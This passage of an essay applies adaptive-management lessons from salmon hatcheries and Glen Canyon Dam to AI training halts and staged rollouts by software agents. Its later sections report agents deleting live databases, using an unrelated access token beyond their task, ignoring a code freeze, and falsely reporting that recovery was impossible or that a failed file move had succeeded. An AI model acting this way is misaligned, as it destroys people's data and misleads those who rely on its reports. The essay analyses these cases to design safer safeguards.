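Detecting a 20% drop takes seven years. The managers can shorten this to three years by accepting a 20% chance of stopping a harmless trial, which is sensible if stopping loses little and continuing might do permanent damage. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, points out that scientists usually want to be 95% sure, while the usual test in public policy is "more likely than not".

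More precise counting helps only up to a point. If good and bad years alone produce a standard deviation of 160, managers would still need four years to detect a 20% drop, even with perfect counts. They could detect it in the same time by treating four independent rivers, even with counting errors twice as large as the original ones. Walters and Holling suspect that larger experiments with cruder monitoring would usually be better than the small, precise ones that ecologists favour. But if the damage might be permanent, the managers would be risking four rivers instead of one.

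The managers also need to decide how often to test. If they stop whenever a single count falls below 670, they have about a 5% chance of stopping a harmless flow each year, and a 40% chance over ten years. They should compare the results with the long-term average rather than with the year before the trial. Lee warns that managers tend to act after an extreme year, and a more ordinary one usually follows whatever they do. If they change the flow after a count of 600, the next count will probably be higher even if the change had no effect.

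### Harm that appears late

A rule to stop at the first visible damage fails if the damage takes time to appear. Suppose a new flow kills 30% of a salmon run's eggs every year, and the managers count only the adults, which return four years later. The counts look normal for the first four years. If they vary as much as in the previous example, the managers need three low counts, in years 5, 6 and 7, before they stop. By then the flow has damaged seven years' eggs, but only three years' losses have appeared in the counts, and the next four returns will be low whatever the managers do.

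Managers who counted newly hatched fish instead could stop after about three years, but only if they knew at what stage the harm occurs. If nobody knows, they should keep the trial small until the longest plausible delay has passed, even if every result so far is good. Software can also cause delayed harm. A new backup program that writes unreadable files causes no visible trouble until someone needs a backup, and by then the last good copy may have expired. The company has to test the backups by restoring files regularly.

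A stopping rule is even less useful when a single application of the treatment is irreversible. For such cases, *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) recommends looking for a similar treatment that is reversible. Power plants on the Hudson River drew in fish larvae, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost as much as $1 billion. Walters describes an alternative in which the plants would synchronise their refuelling shutdowns on a two-year cycle, so that the number of larvae drawn in would rise and fall and researchers could see whether the fish population responded. This would cost several million dollars a year, but the plants could end the arrangement at any time.

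### The salmon hatcheries and their start dates

In 1974 Canada began a $300 million programme to increase its Pacific salmon. According to Walters and Holling, the planners intended to spend ten years mainly on pilot studies, and then expand the methods that worked best. For engineering and economic reasons, most of the early money went into large hatcheries. Staff put coded wire tags in young fish to measure how many survived after release. The hatcheries did well at first. Then survival at sea dropped sharply for fish from several of them, especially chinook salmon, and stayed low.

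The programme's biologists blamed the warm water present in the North Pacific since the late 1970s. Critics replied that wild salmon in the same ocean had shown no consistent decline. Supporters answered that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water, for example because more of them carried diseases that get worse in the heat. Researchers could rule out one disease after another without refuting this explanation, because some other mechanism might be responsible.

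Statisticians call this a time-treatment interaction, meaning that the effect of a treatment depends on conditions when it begins. If all the treated units start together, adding more treated or untreated units will not solve the problem. Walters and Holling recommend a "staircase" design, in which managers start treating different units in different years. A simplified example with invented dates shows how staggered starts separate the two explanations.

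| Hatchery opens | If hatcheries fail after five good years | If warm water from 1980 is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Good until 1980, then poor | Good until 1980, then poor |
| 1980 | Good until 1985, then poor | Poor from the start |
| 1985 | Good until 1990, then poor | Poor from the start |

A few of the real hatcheries opened in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and they seemed to be going through the same drop from high to low survival. This counts against the warm-water explanation. But a proper test would have taken at least 25 years, not the ten the planners had allowed. A staircase design also requires more units than most field studies have.

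It also cannot distinguish between every pair of explanations. In 1997 Walters described another possible explanation, that hatcheries were releasing more young salmon than the ocean could support. Since total releases had grown over the years, this too could make later hatcheries do badly from the start. Managers could test this explanation by cutting releases, but that might reduce the catch by $10 million to $100 million a year.

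If a company moves every customer to a new procedure in the same week that an unrelated software update arrives, it can't easily tell the effects of the two changes apart. Staggering the customers' start dates separates them. It also limits delayed harm, because many customers will still be using the old procedure when the first faults appear.

### The Glen Canyon Dam experiments

Managers of the Colorado River cannot stagger a treatment across sites because they have only one. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, note that experiments there mainly use one kind of treatment, releasing water from Glen Canyon Dam, and that no comparable dam can serve as a control. Researchers therefore have to compare the river's response with the predictions of rival models.

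The programme includes high flows to rebuild sandbars, "bug flows" for aquatic insects, flows to manage trout, and "cool mix" flows to stop smallmouth bass from spawning. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs the dam, used AI to summarise the results after a February meeting and warned that the summary might contain errors. High flows have generally deposited sand on the bars, but sand high on the banks is declining because such flows are infrequent and erosion continues. Bug flows have increased caddisflies, while midges have declined. The threatened humpback chub is abundant and has grown faster in warm water, but the warmth has also contributed to the poor state of the trout fishery.

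The main dispute is about bass, which live near the warm surface of the reservoir, Lake Powell. As the lake shrinks, more surface water and more bass pass through the generators into the river, where bass may prey on the chub. *Glen Canyon Dam* explains that the agency revised its plan partly because of this threat. In 2024 and 2025, the agency cooled the river by releasing deeper water that bypassed the generators. Replacing the lost electricity cost $19 million in the first year and $6.5 million in the second. According to the meeting summary, evidence suggested that the releases had reduced the number of young bass, but more bass could still come through the dam. Members of the programme's work group disagreed about how effective and necessary the releases were.

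In August 2026 the agency decided not to repeat the cold releases. Newsday (2026) reports that the agency considers recommending cold water when the river's daily average temperature exceeds about 15.5°C for three days in a row. The river had regularly been above that for more than a month, and was at about 20.5°C. But the region had just had its worst snowpack on record, the lake was about 23% full, and the agency cited "significant hydropower generation concerns". It planned instead to remove bass, alter backwaters and develop structural solutions. Electricity buyers welcomed the decision, while the conservation group American Rivers called the cold releases the most effective defence against the bass. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reports that conditions had met the scientific thresholds for ecological and recreational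 releases, but the administration decided against them.

The agency did not break its temperature rule, because the rule only required it to consider a release. A rule like that leaves the decision until acting is most expensive. Electricity customers can recover from an expensive summer, but bass may be impossible to remove once they are established. This is a strong argument for the release, though how strong depends on how likely the bass are to establish themselves without it.

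The warm summer of 2026 also provides an unplanned comparison with the two cooled summers. If many young bass appear, that will support the case for cold releases, but researchers will have to allow for the unusually low lake, which can itself let more bass through.

In July, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced an "adaptive decision framework" for the river through 2036. The dispute went to court on 2 December, when an environmental group sued the agency and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon's Imperiled Fish* (2026) alleges that the new operations lack necessary protection for the chub and another fish, the razorback sucker, and that the agency has delayed promised conservation measures for decades.

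### How often anyone completes the cycle

Despite these troubles, the Glen Canyon programme has gone further than most adaptive management programmes. Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in relevant fields. Only 61 claimed to describe programmes that had carried it out, and these covered 54 projects. Quantitative results were available for 27 of the projects, and only 13 compared their results with a conceptual model. At most four of the 13 lasted more than ten years. None of the 13 was a fishery, although the method began in fisheries.

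These are counts of publications, so they may miss programmes that agencies never wrote up. But a separate review, *Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012), found similar gaps. It examined 187 papers from 2009, of which 15 reported applying the method. On average, those 15 included fewer than five of the method's eight components. They most often left out participation by outsiders and repetition of the cycle. Managers cannot use what they have learned unless they repeat the cycle. Nine of the 15 reported success, but none compared the benefits with those of managing another way.

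Walters's own experience was no better. He had taken part in 25 planning exercises over twenty years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, only two of which he considered well designed. In two other cases, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared or turned into endless modelling. A decade later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reported that there had been more than 100 attempts and that most had failed because nobody started an experimental programme. He traced most of these failures to a lack of resources for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work.

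Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, reviewed 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% concerned the management process, such as money, staff, methods and leadership, 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. These shares are hard to interpret because the researchers put 11 of their 16 types of obstacle in the process group, which would have had 69% of the total even if every type had been equally common. They also counted poor leadership and a discouraging organisational culture as process problems, though others would call them institutional.

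### Why organisations avoid learning

Walters argues that inaction is often a rational choice for officials. If they start an experiment, they immediately face complaints from people who lose money and the risk of embarrassment if it fails. The consequences of waiting are less immediate. Officials can say they are allowing time for more research. The problem may also go away by itself, and even a short delay may leave the decision to a successor.

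Johnson and Pine extend this argument to institutions. Decision makers avoid discussing uncertainty because it exposes them to criticism for results they only partly control. If an agency rewards compliance more reliably than candour, it will gradually fill its senior positions with people who are good at avoiding conflict. An official who changes a policy in response to evidence may even suffer for implying that the earlier decision was wrong. In their view, training and better models will achieve little unless agencies also reward people for revising their decisions.

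A programme can be adaptive in name only. In such a programme, nobody has written down rival hypotheses, monitoring is underfunded, and there is no rule for what to change if the results differ from what managers expected. Years later, it has produced reports and data, but managers have learned nothing that affects a decision. Walters gives an example from California in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*. The law there required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine reserves. Many people helped choose the reserves, but there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out whether the reserves worked.

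Johnson and Pine recommend that staff keep a decision record and update it every cycle with the objectives, models, actions and results, and the reasons for any change. They also want agencies to create a post for a decision analyst with no policy agenda, who keeps the process going from planning to action. They argue from experience and case histories rather than a comparison of agencies with different incentives, so their evidence doesn't show how much these reforms would help. The duck programme shows that a government agency can sustain the yearly cycle for decades, but Johnson and Pine find that even there, wider institutional reform is still mostly an aspiration.

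### Whether the method asks too much

The method itself may be partly at fault. An experiment needs a clear hypothesis, a way to control for other influences, and opportunities to repeat it. Lee observes that none of these is easy to achieve in conservation, and he concludes that adaptive management has so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. He would use it only after the opposing sides have agreed on the questions it should answer. Otherwise, they will carry their policy dispute into the experiment.

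Experiments can also take a long time. Walters notes that populations of fish and other vertebrates seldom show their full response in less than a decade or two. An experiment therefore rarely looks worthwhile in economic analyses that discount the future at 3% a year or more. Some experiments are also too dangerous. To find out whether fishing or the environment causes swings in the number of Pacific halibut, managers would have to keep fishing hard while the stock was declining.

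Both explanations have some support in Walters's 25 cases. Planners failed to find a practical experiment in only two of them, which suggests that the method's demands could usually be met. But most of the experiments that took place were poorly designed, and better incentives would not provide a comparable river to use as a control or shorten the time needed to see effects on long-lived fish.

Dam operators on the Columbia River released extra water to help young salmon reach the sea faster, giving up more than $40 million a year in electricity. Other conditions were changing too, so nobody could tell whether the extra water helped. Walters suggested alternating high and ordinary flows, which would have made the effect easier to detect and lost less power.

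### Stopping an AI system

An AI developer can usually stop an experiment faster than a river manager can, because it can shut down a training run on its own computers. But someone still has to notice a problem and decide to act. Environmental programmes often fail at those stages, and a developer has similar reasons to delay. A pause delays the company's work immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and may fall on other people. This reluctance to act is more dangerous in the middle of a training run, because doing nothing lets the experiment continue, whereas for a fisheries agency it usually means not starting one.

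A model could also cause delayed harm, as the hatcheries did after doing well at first. It might behave well throughout training and show a fault only after people have come to depend on it. Halting it then would stop new output but not undo what it had already done.

A developer can also confuse the effects of its safety measures. Suppose that after a serious incident it pauses training, restricts what its models can access and adds reviews. If fewer problems follow, any of these changes could be the reason, or it may just be that serious incidents are rare. The developer could keep the restrictions in every project and introduce the pauses and reviews at different times in different projects, to see which of the two prevents problems.

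The Glen Canyon dispute suggests how to write the stopping rule. If a result only requires managers to consider a halt, they will have to argue for one when stopping is most expensive. The developer can instead make the halt automatic and require that someone who isn't responsible for meeting the training schedule approve any restart.

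## A worked exploration plan for a software agent

An automatic halt can end a trial, but it can't restore a database that an agent deleted in the first few seconds. A company planning a trial should therefore know how current agents behave when a step is irreversible and some facts are missing.

### How often agents act on incomplete information

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents short requests, such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Each agent could search the reservations, open any of them and permanently cancel one. In the main runs, two reservations matched the name, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search showed about the second reservation. They tested 36 earlier agents on 16 such tasks and, in October 2026, ran part of the test on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1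 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no hint of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
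| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the search count included the second reservation, the newest models opened it and then cancelled neither one. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, but many still cancelled the reservation they were viewing.

If the search returns only the first match, an agent sees the same thing whether there are two reservations or one. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent will then act without asking equally often in both cases, by much the same reasoning as for the two unlabelled buttons. A warning in the prompt doesn't solve this. When the researchers told the earlier agents to ask if several records matched, the share that acted without asking when they saw a count of two fell from 54% to 9%. When agents saw only the first match, the warning made them hold back about as often with one reservation, needlessly,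 as with two.

The researchers also tested whether agents tell the user about a doubtful action while the user can still reverse it. They gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for restoring whatever they had cancelled. Agents that had previously held back now acted more. Twelve agents acted when the search counted a second record, and 11 of those told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool was therefore often of little use, because the user didn't know there was anything to undo.

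A more realistic test used 87 customer service tasks from an existing benchmark for a simulated shop. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the lookup to require a matching street address. The agents no longer changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name. The simulated customers always knew their address and gave it truthfully.

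The reservation tasks are artificial, and an agent that picks the first of two matches may happen to be right, so these percentages are not error rates for agents at work. The differences between lookups are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned each agent its lookup. These differences suggest that a company should fix its tools before it tries to make its agents more cautious.

### Databases that agents have deleted

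In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. He had also assumed that the test version of the application used a separate database, but the test and live versions used the same one.

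The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. In a post of 19 July, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases.

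A similar loss hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer while working on an unrelated problem and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required.

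Whether anyone could undo the deletion depended on how the agent made the request. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent directly by a program deleted the volume at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way earlier that month, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the loss was permanent. The PocketOS deletion also made the backups disappear from view. Railway recovered the data from its own systems and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that direct requests would now have the same 48-hour window.

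In February 2026, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev lost the database of his online course platform. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, writing as alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of systems he already had. While an agent, Claude Code, was deleting the duplicates, he copied the file to his new computer. The agent loaded it and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work. This also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

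Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), relays a developer's July post about Claude Opus 5. The agent ran a migration tool that wipes a scratch database before using it, but gave the tool the live database's address. The tool reset all 22 tables. This agent did stop and report its mistake, and the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

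We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy data, because the owners chose to publish them. Owners who recovered their data may also be more willing to talk. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, the loss of months of work, but the report is second-hand.

### Two hundred databases

Suppose an agent can use a new procedure to migrate 200 customer databases. If the procedure works, the company saves $100 on each database. The procedure has a 0.1 probability of being faulty, in which case it saves nothing and permanently corrupts the records in every database it touches, at a loss of $5,000 per database. The company can also leave the databases alone, which gains and loses nothing.

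If the agent migrates them all at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 200 × $100 − 0.1 × 200 × $5,000 = $18,000 − $100,000 = −$82,000

A company that knew in advance whether the procedure worked would migrate only if it did, and would gain $18,000 on average. That is the value of perfect information here. The company can get most of it by migrating one database first, if its checks always reveal a fault:

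$18,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $17,500

Real checks miss things. Suppose they catch 80% of faults. If they miss one, the agent goes on to corrupt all 200 databases and the company loses $1,000,000. The trial is then worth

$18,000 − 0.1 × (0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $1,000,000) = −$2,400

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault after a clean trial is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. Migrating a database gains $100 if there is no fault and loses $5,000 if there is, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is below 100 / 5,100, or about 2.0%. A clean trial therefore isn't enough to justify migrating the rest. Each percentage point that better checks add to the detection rate raises the plan's expected value by $995, and the plan breaks even at a detection rate of about 82%.

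### A second stage

The company could instead expand in stages. The agent migrates one database, the company checks it, the agent migrates nine more, and the company checks again before going on to the other 190. If the two checks err independently, a fault has an 80% chance of ruining one database, a 16% chance of ruining ten and a 4% chance of ruining all 200:

$18,000 − 0.1 × (0.8 × $5,000 + 0.16 × $50,000 + 0.04 × $1,000,000) = $12,800

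If the checks share a blind spot, any fault that gets past the first check also gets past the second. The plan is then worth −$2,400 again, and the second stage has added nothing but delay. Let c be the chance that the second check catches a fault the first one missed. The value of the plan is

−$2,400 + $19,000 × c

so the second check has to catch at least 13% of the faults that the first one missed for the plan to break even.

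Running the same test on nine more databases may give a value of c close to zero, much as copies of one agent tend to repeat its mistakes. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a user asked the coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and lost the files one by one as it tried to move them. It then checked the old folder, found it empty and reported that the move was complete. The old folder would have been empty whether the agent had moved the files or destroyed them. In the migration, the second check should use a different method from the first. For example, if the first counts the records, the second could compare their contents with the originals.

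### Backups and experts

The company can also change the action itself. If it makes a backup of every database and tests that it can restore each one, corruption becomes repairable at a cost. Suppose a tested backup costs $20 and restoring a database costs $200. With no trial at all, the migration is worth

$18,000 − 200 × $20 − 0.1 × 200 × $200 = $10,000

The expected value is lower than with two independent checks, but the company can lose at most $44,000. The two-stage plan still has a 0.4% chance of losing $1,000,000.

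This calculation depends on the testing. If the backups fail with probability f, and a failure costs $5,000 per database instead of $200, the plan's value drops to $10,000 − $96,000 × f, which reaches zero when f is just over 10%. Grigorev had assumed that his backups would survive the loss of the database. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, and a program rebuilds the database from a backup every night and runs a simple query on it. That query shows only that the copy opens, so for the migration the company would also need to check that the restored records are correct.

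The people who restore a database should not rely on the agent that damaged it. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, and Vanlightly argues that whatever misled an agent into causing damage may also mislead it when it tries to repair the damage. He recommends recovery systems that work independently of the agent.

Another possibility is to have an expert examine the trial database. If this costs $500 and catches 95% of faults, a trial on one database is worth

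$18,000 − $500 − 0.1 × (0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000) = $12,025

The fee is small compared with the $14,925 that the extra 15 percentage points of detection are worth, although the 95% figure is a guess.

Finally, the company can combine a trial with backups. It backs up and migrates one database, applies the ordinary 80% checks, and pays for the other 199 backups only if the trial looks clean. The combined plan is worth

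0.9 × ($20,000 − $4,000) − 0.08 × $220 − 0.02 × $44,000 = $13,502

The second term covers a fault the company catches in the trial, and the third covers one it misses and has to repair in all 200 databases.

### If the probability of a fault is not 0.1

The company doesn't know that the probability is exactly 0.1. The table shows what each plan is worth at four probabilities and which step of the procedure it represents.

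| Plan | Step it represents | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all the databases alone | Abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Migrate all at once | None | $9,800 | −$31,000 | −$82,000 | −$286,000 |
| Trial on one, perfect checks | Working out what information is worth | $19,750 | $18,750 | $17,500 | $12,500 |
| Trial on one, 80% checks | Limiting the damage | $17,760 | $8,800 | −$2,400 | −$47,200 |
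| Two stages, independent checks | Monitoring, with a chance to stop | $19,280 | $16,400 | $12,800 | −$1,600 |
| Two stages, shared blind spot | The same, done badly | $17,760 | $8,800 | −$2,400 | −$47,200 |
| Tested backups, no trial | Making the action undoable | $15,400 | $13,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |
| Trial on one, expert check | Asking for help | $18,753 | $15,763 | $12,025 | −$2,925 |
| Trial on one, 80% checks and backups | Limiting the damage and making it undoable | $15,750 | $14,751 | $13,502 | $8,507 |

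If the probability of a fault is 1%, the agent would gain on average by migrating everything at once, but even a trial with imperfect checks is worth nearly twice as much. Backups look expensive at this probability because the company pays for all of them whether or not anything goes wrong. Two stages with independent checks are the best realistic plan until the probability of a fault reaches about 8.5%. Above that, a trial with backups is better, and it remains worthwhile up to 64%.

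A company that can only narrow the probability to between 5% and 30% should choose the trial with backups. Its value falls from $14,751 at 5% to $8,507 at 30%, where every other realistic plan loses money. At 5%, the trial is worth about $1,650 less than two independent checks, a modest premium for not having to estimate the probability precisely or trust that the checks are independent.

### Faults that nobody listed

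The example has only one kind of fault, which appears in every database. Suppose instead that a fault corrupts only databases with some unusual feature, and that 5% of customers have such a database. A trial on one database chosen at random has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and a trial on ten has a 60% chance. Choosing the oldest, largest and strangest databases would work better than choosing at random, although it won't help with a feature that nobody knows is unusual.

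The example also assumes that the agent follows the plan. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted a volume unrelated to its task. Grigorev's agent used the wrong file, and Claude Opus 5 gave a migration tool the wrong address. None of these losses came from a hidden flaw in a new procedure, so a trial of the procedure might not have revealed the danger. The company should therefore issue the agent a credential that works only for the databases in the current stage, and store the backups where that credential can't reach them. Then even a badly confused agent could damage only one database during the first trial.

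Something else may still go wrong. Let q be the probability of a fault that passes every check and also ruins the backups. The trial with backups would then be worth

(1 − q) × $13,502 − q × $1,004,000

which is negative if q is above about 1.3%. The company can't estimate q from a list of known faults. It can reduce what is at stake by staggering the migrations over several months.

### Losses borne by others

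All these figures combine the company's savings with its customers' losses as if they belonged to the same person. If the company's contracts limited its liability to $500 for each corrupted database, migrating everything at once would look worth $8,000 to the company, even though its customers would lose $90,000 on average.

The company might also make the subtler mistake of counting only its own losses. With liability capped at $500, a single trial with 80% checks looks worth $15,960 to the company, while the trial with backups is still worth $13,502. The company would save money by dropping the backups, but customers would bear most of the added risk. An agent given the company's own accounts as its objective will make the same choice even if it calculates perfectly.

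PocketOS's customers were in this position. Before the data were restored, ACS quoted the founder as saying that three months of reservations were gone. The car rental firms that relied on those reservations had no part in choosing the agent, the token or the backup arrangements. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data were later recovered, but the recovery could not undo the weekend's disruption.

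The company can ask for a volunteer for the trial and promise to cover the full $5,000 if the migration fails. This adds nothing to the total cost, since the calculation already includes that loss. But $5,000 may not make up for losing a clinic's only record of a patient's allergies, and the patient never agreed to the trial.
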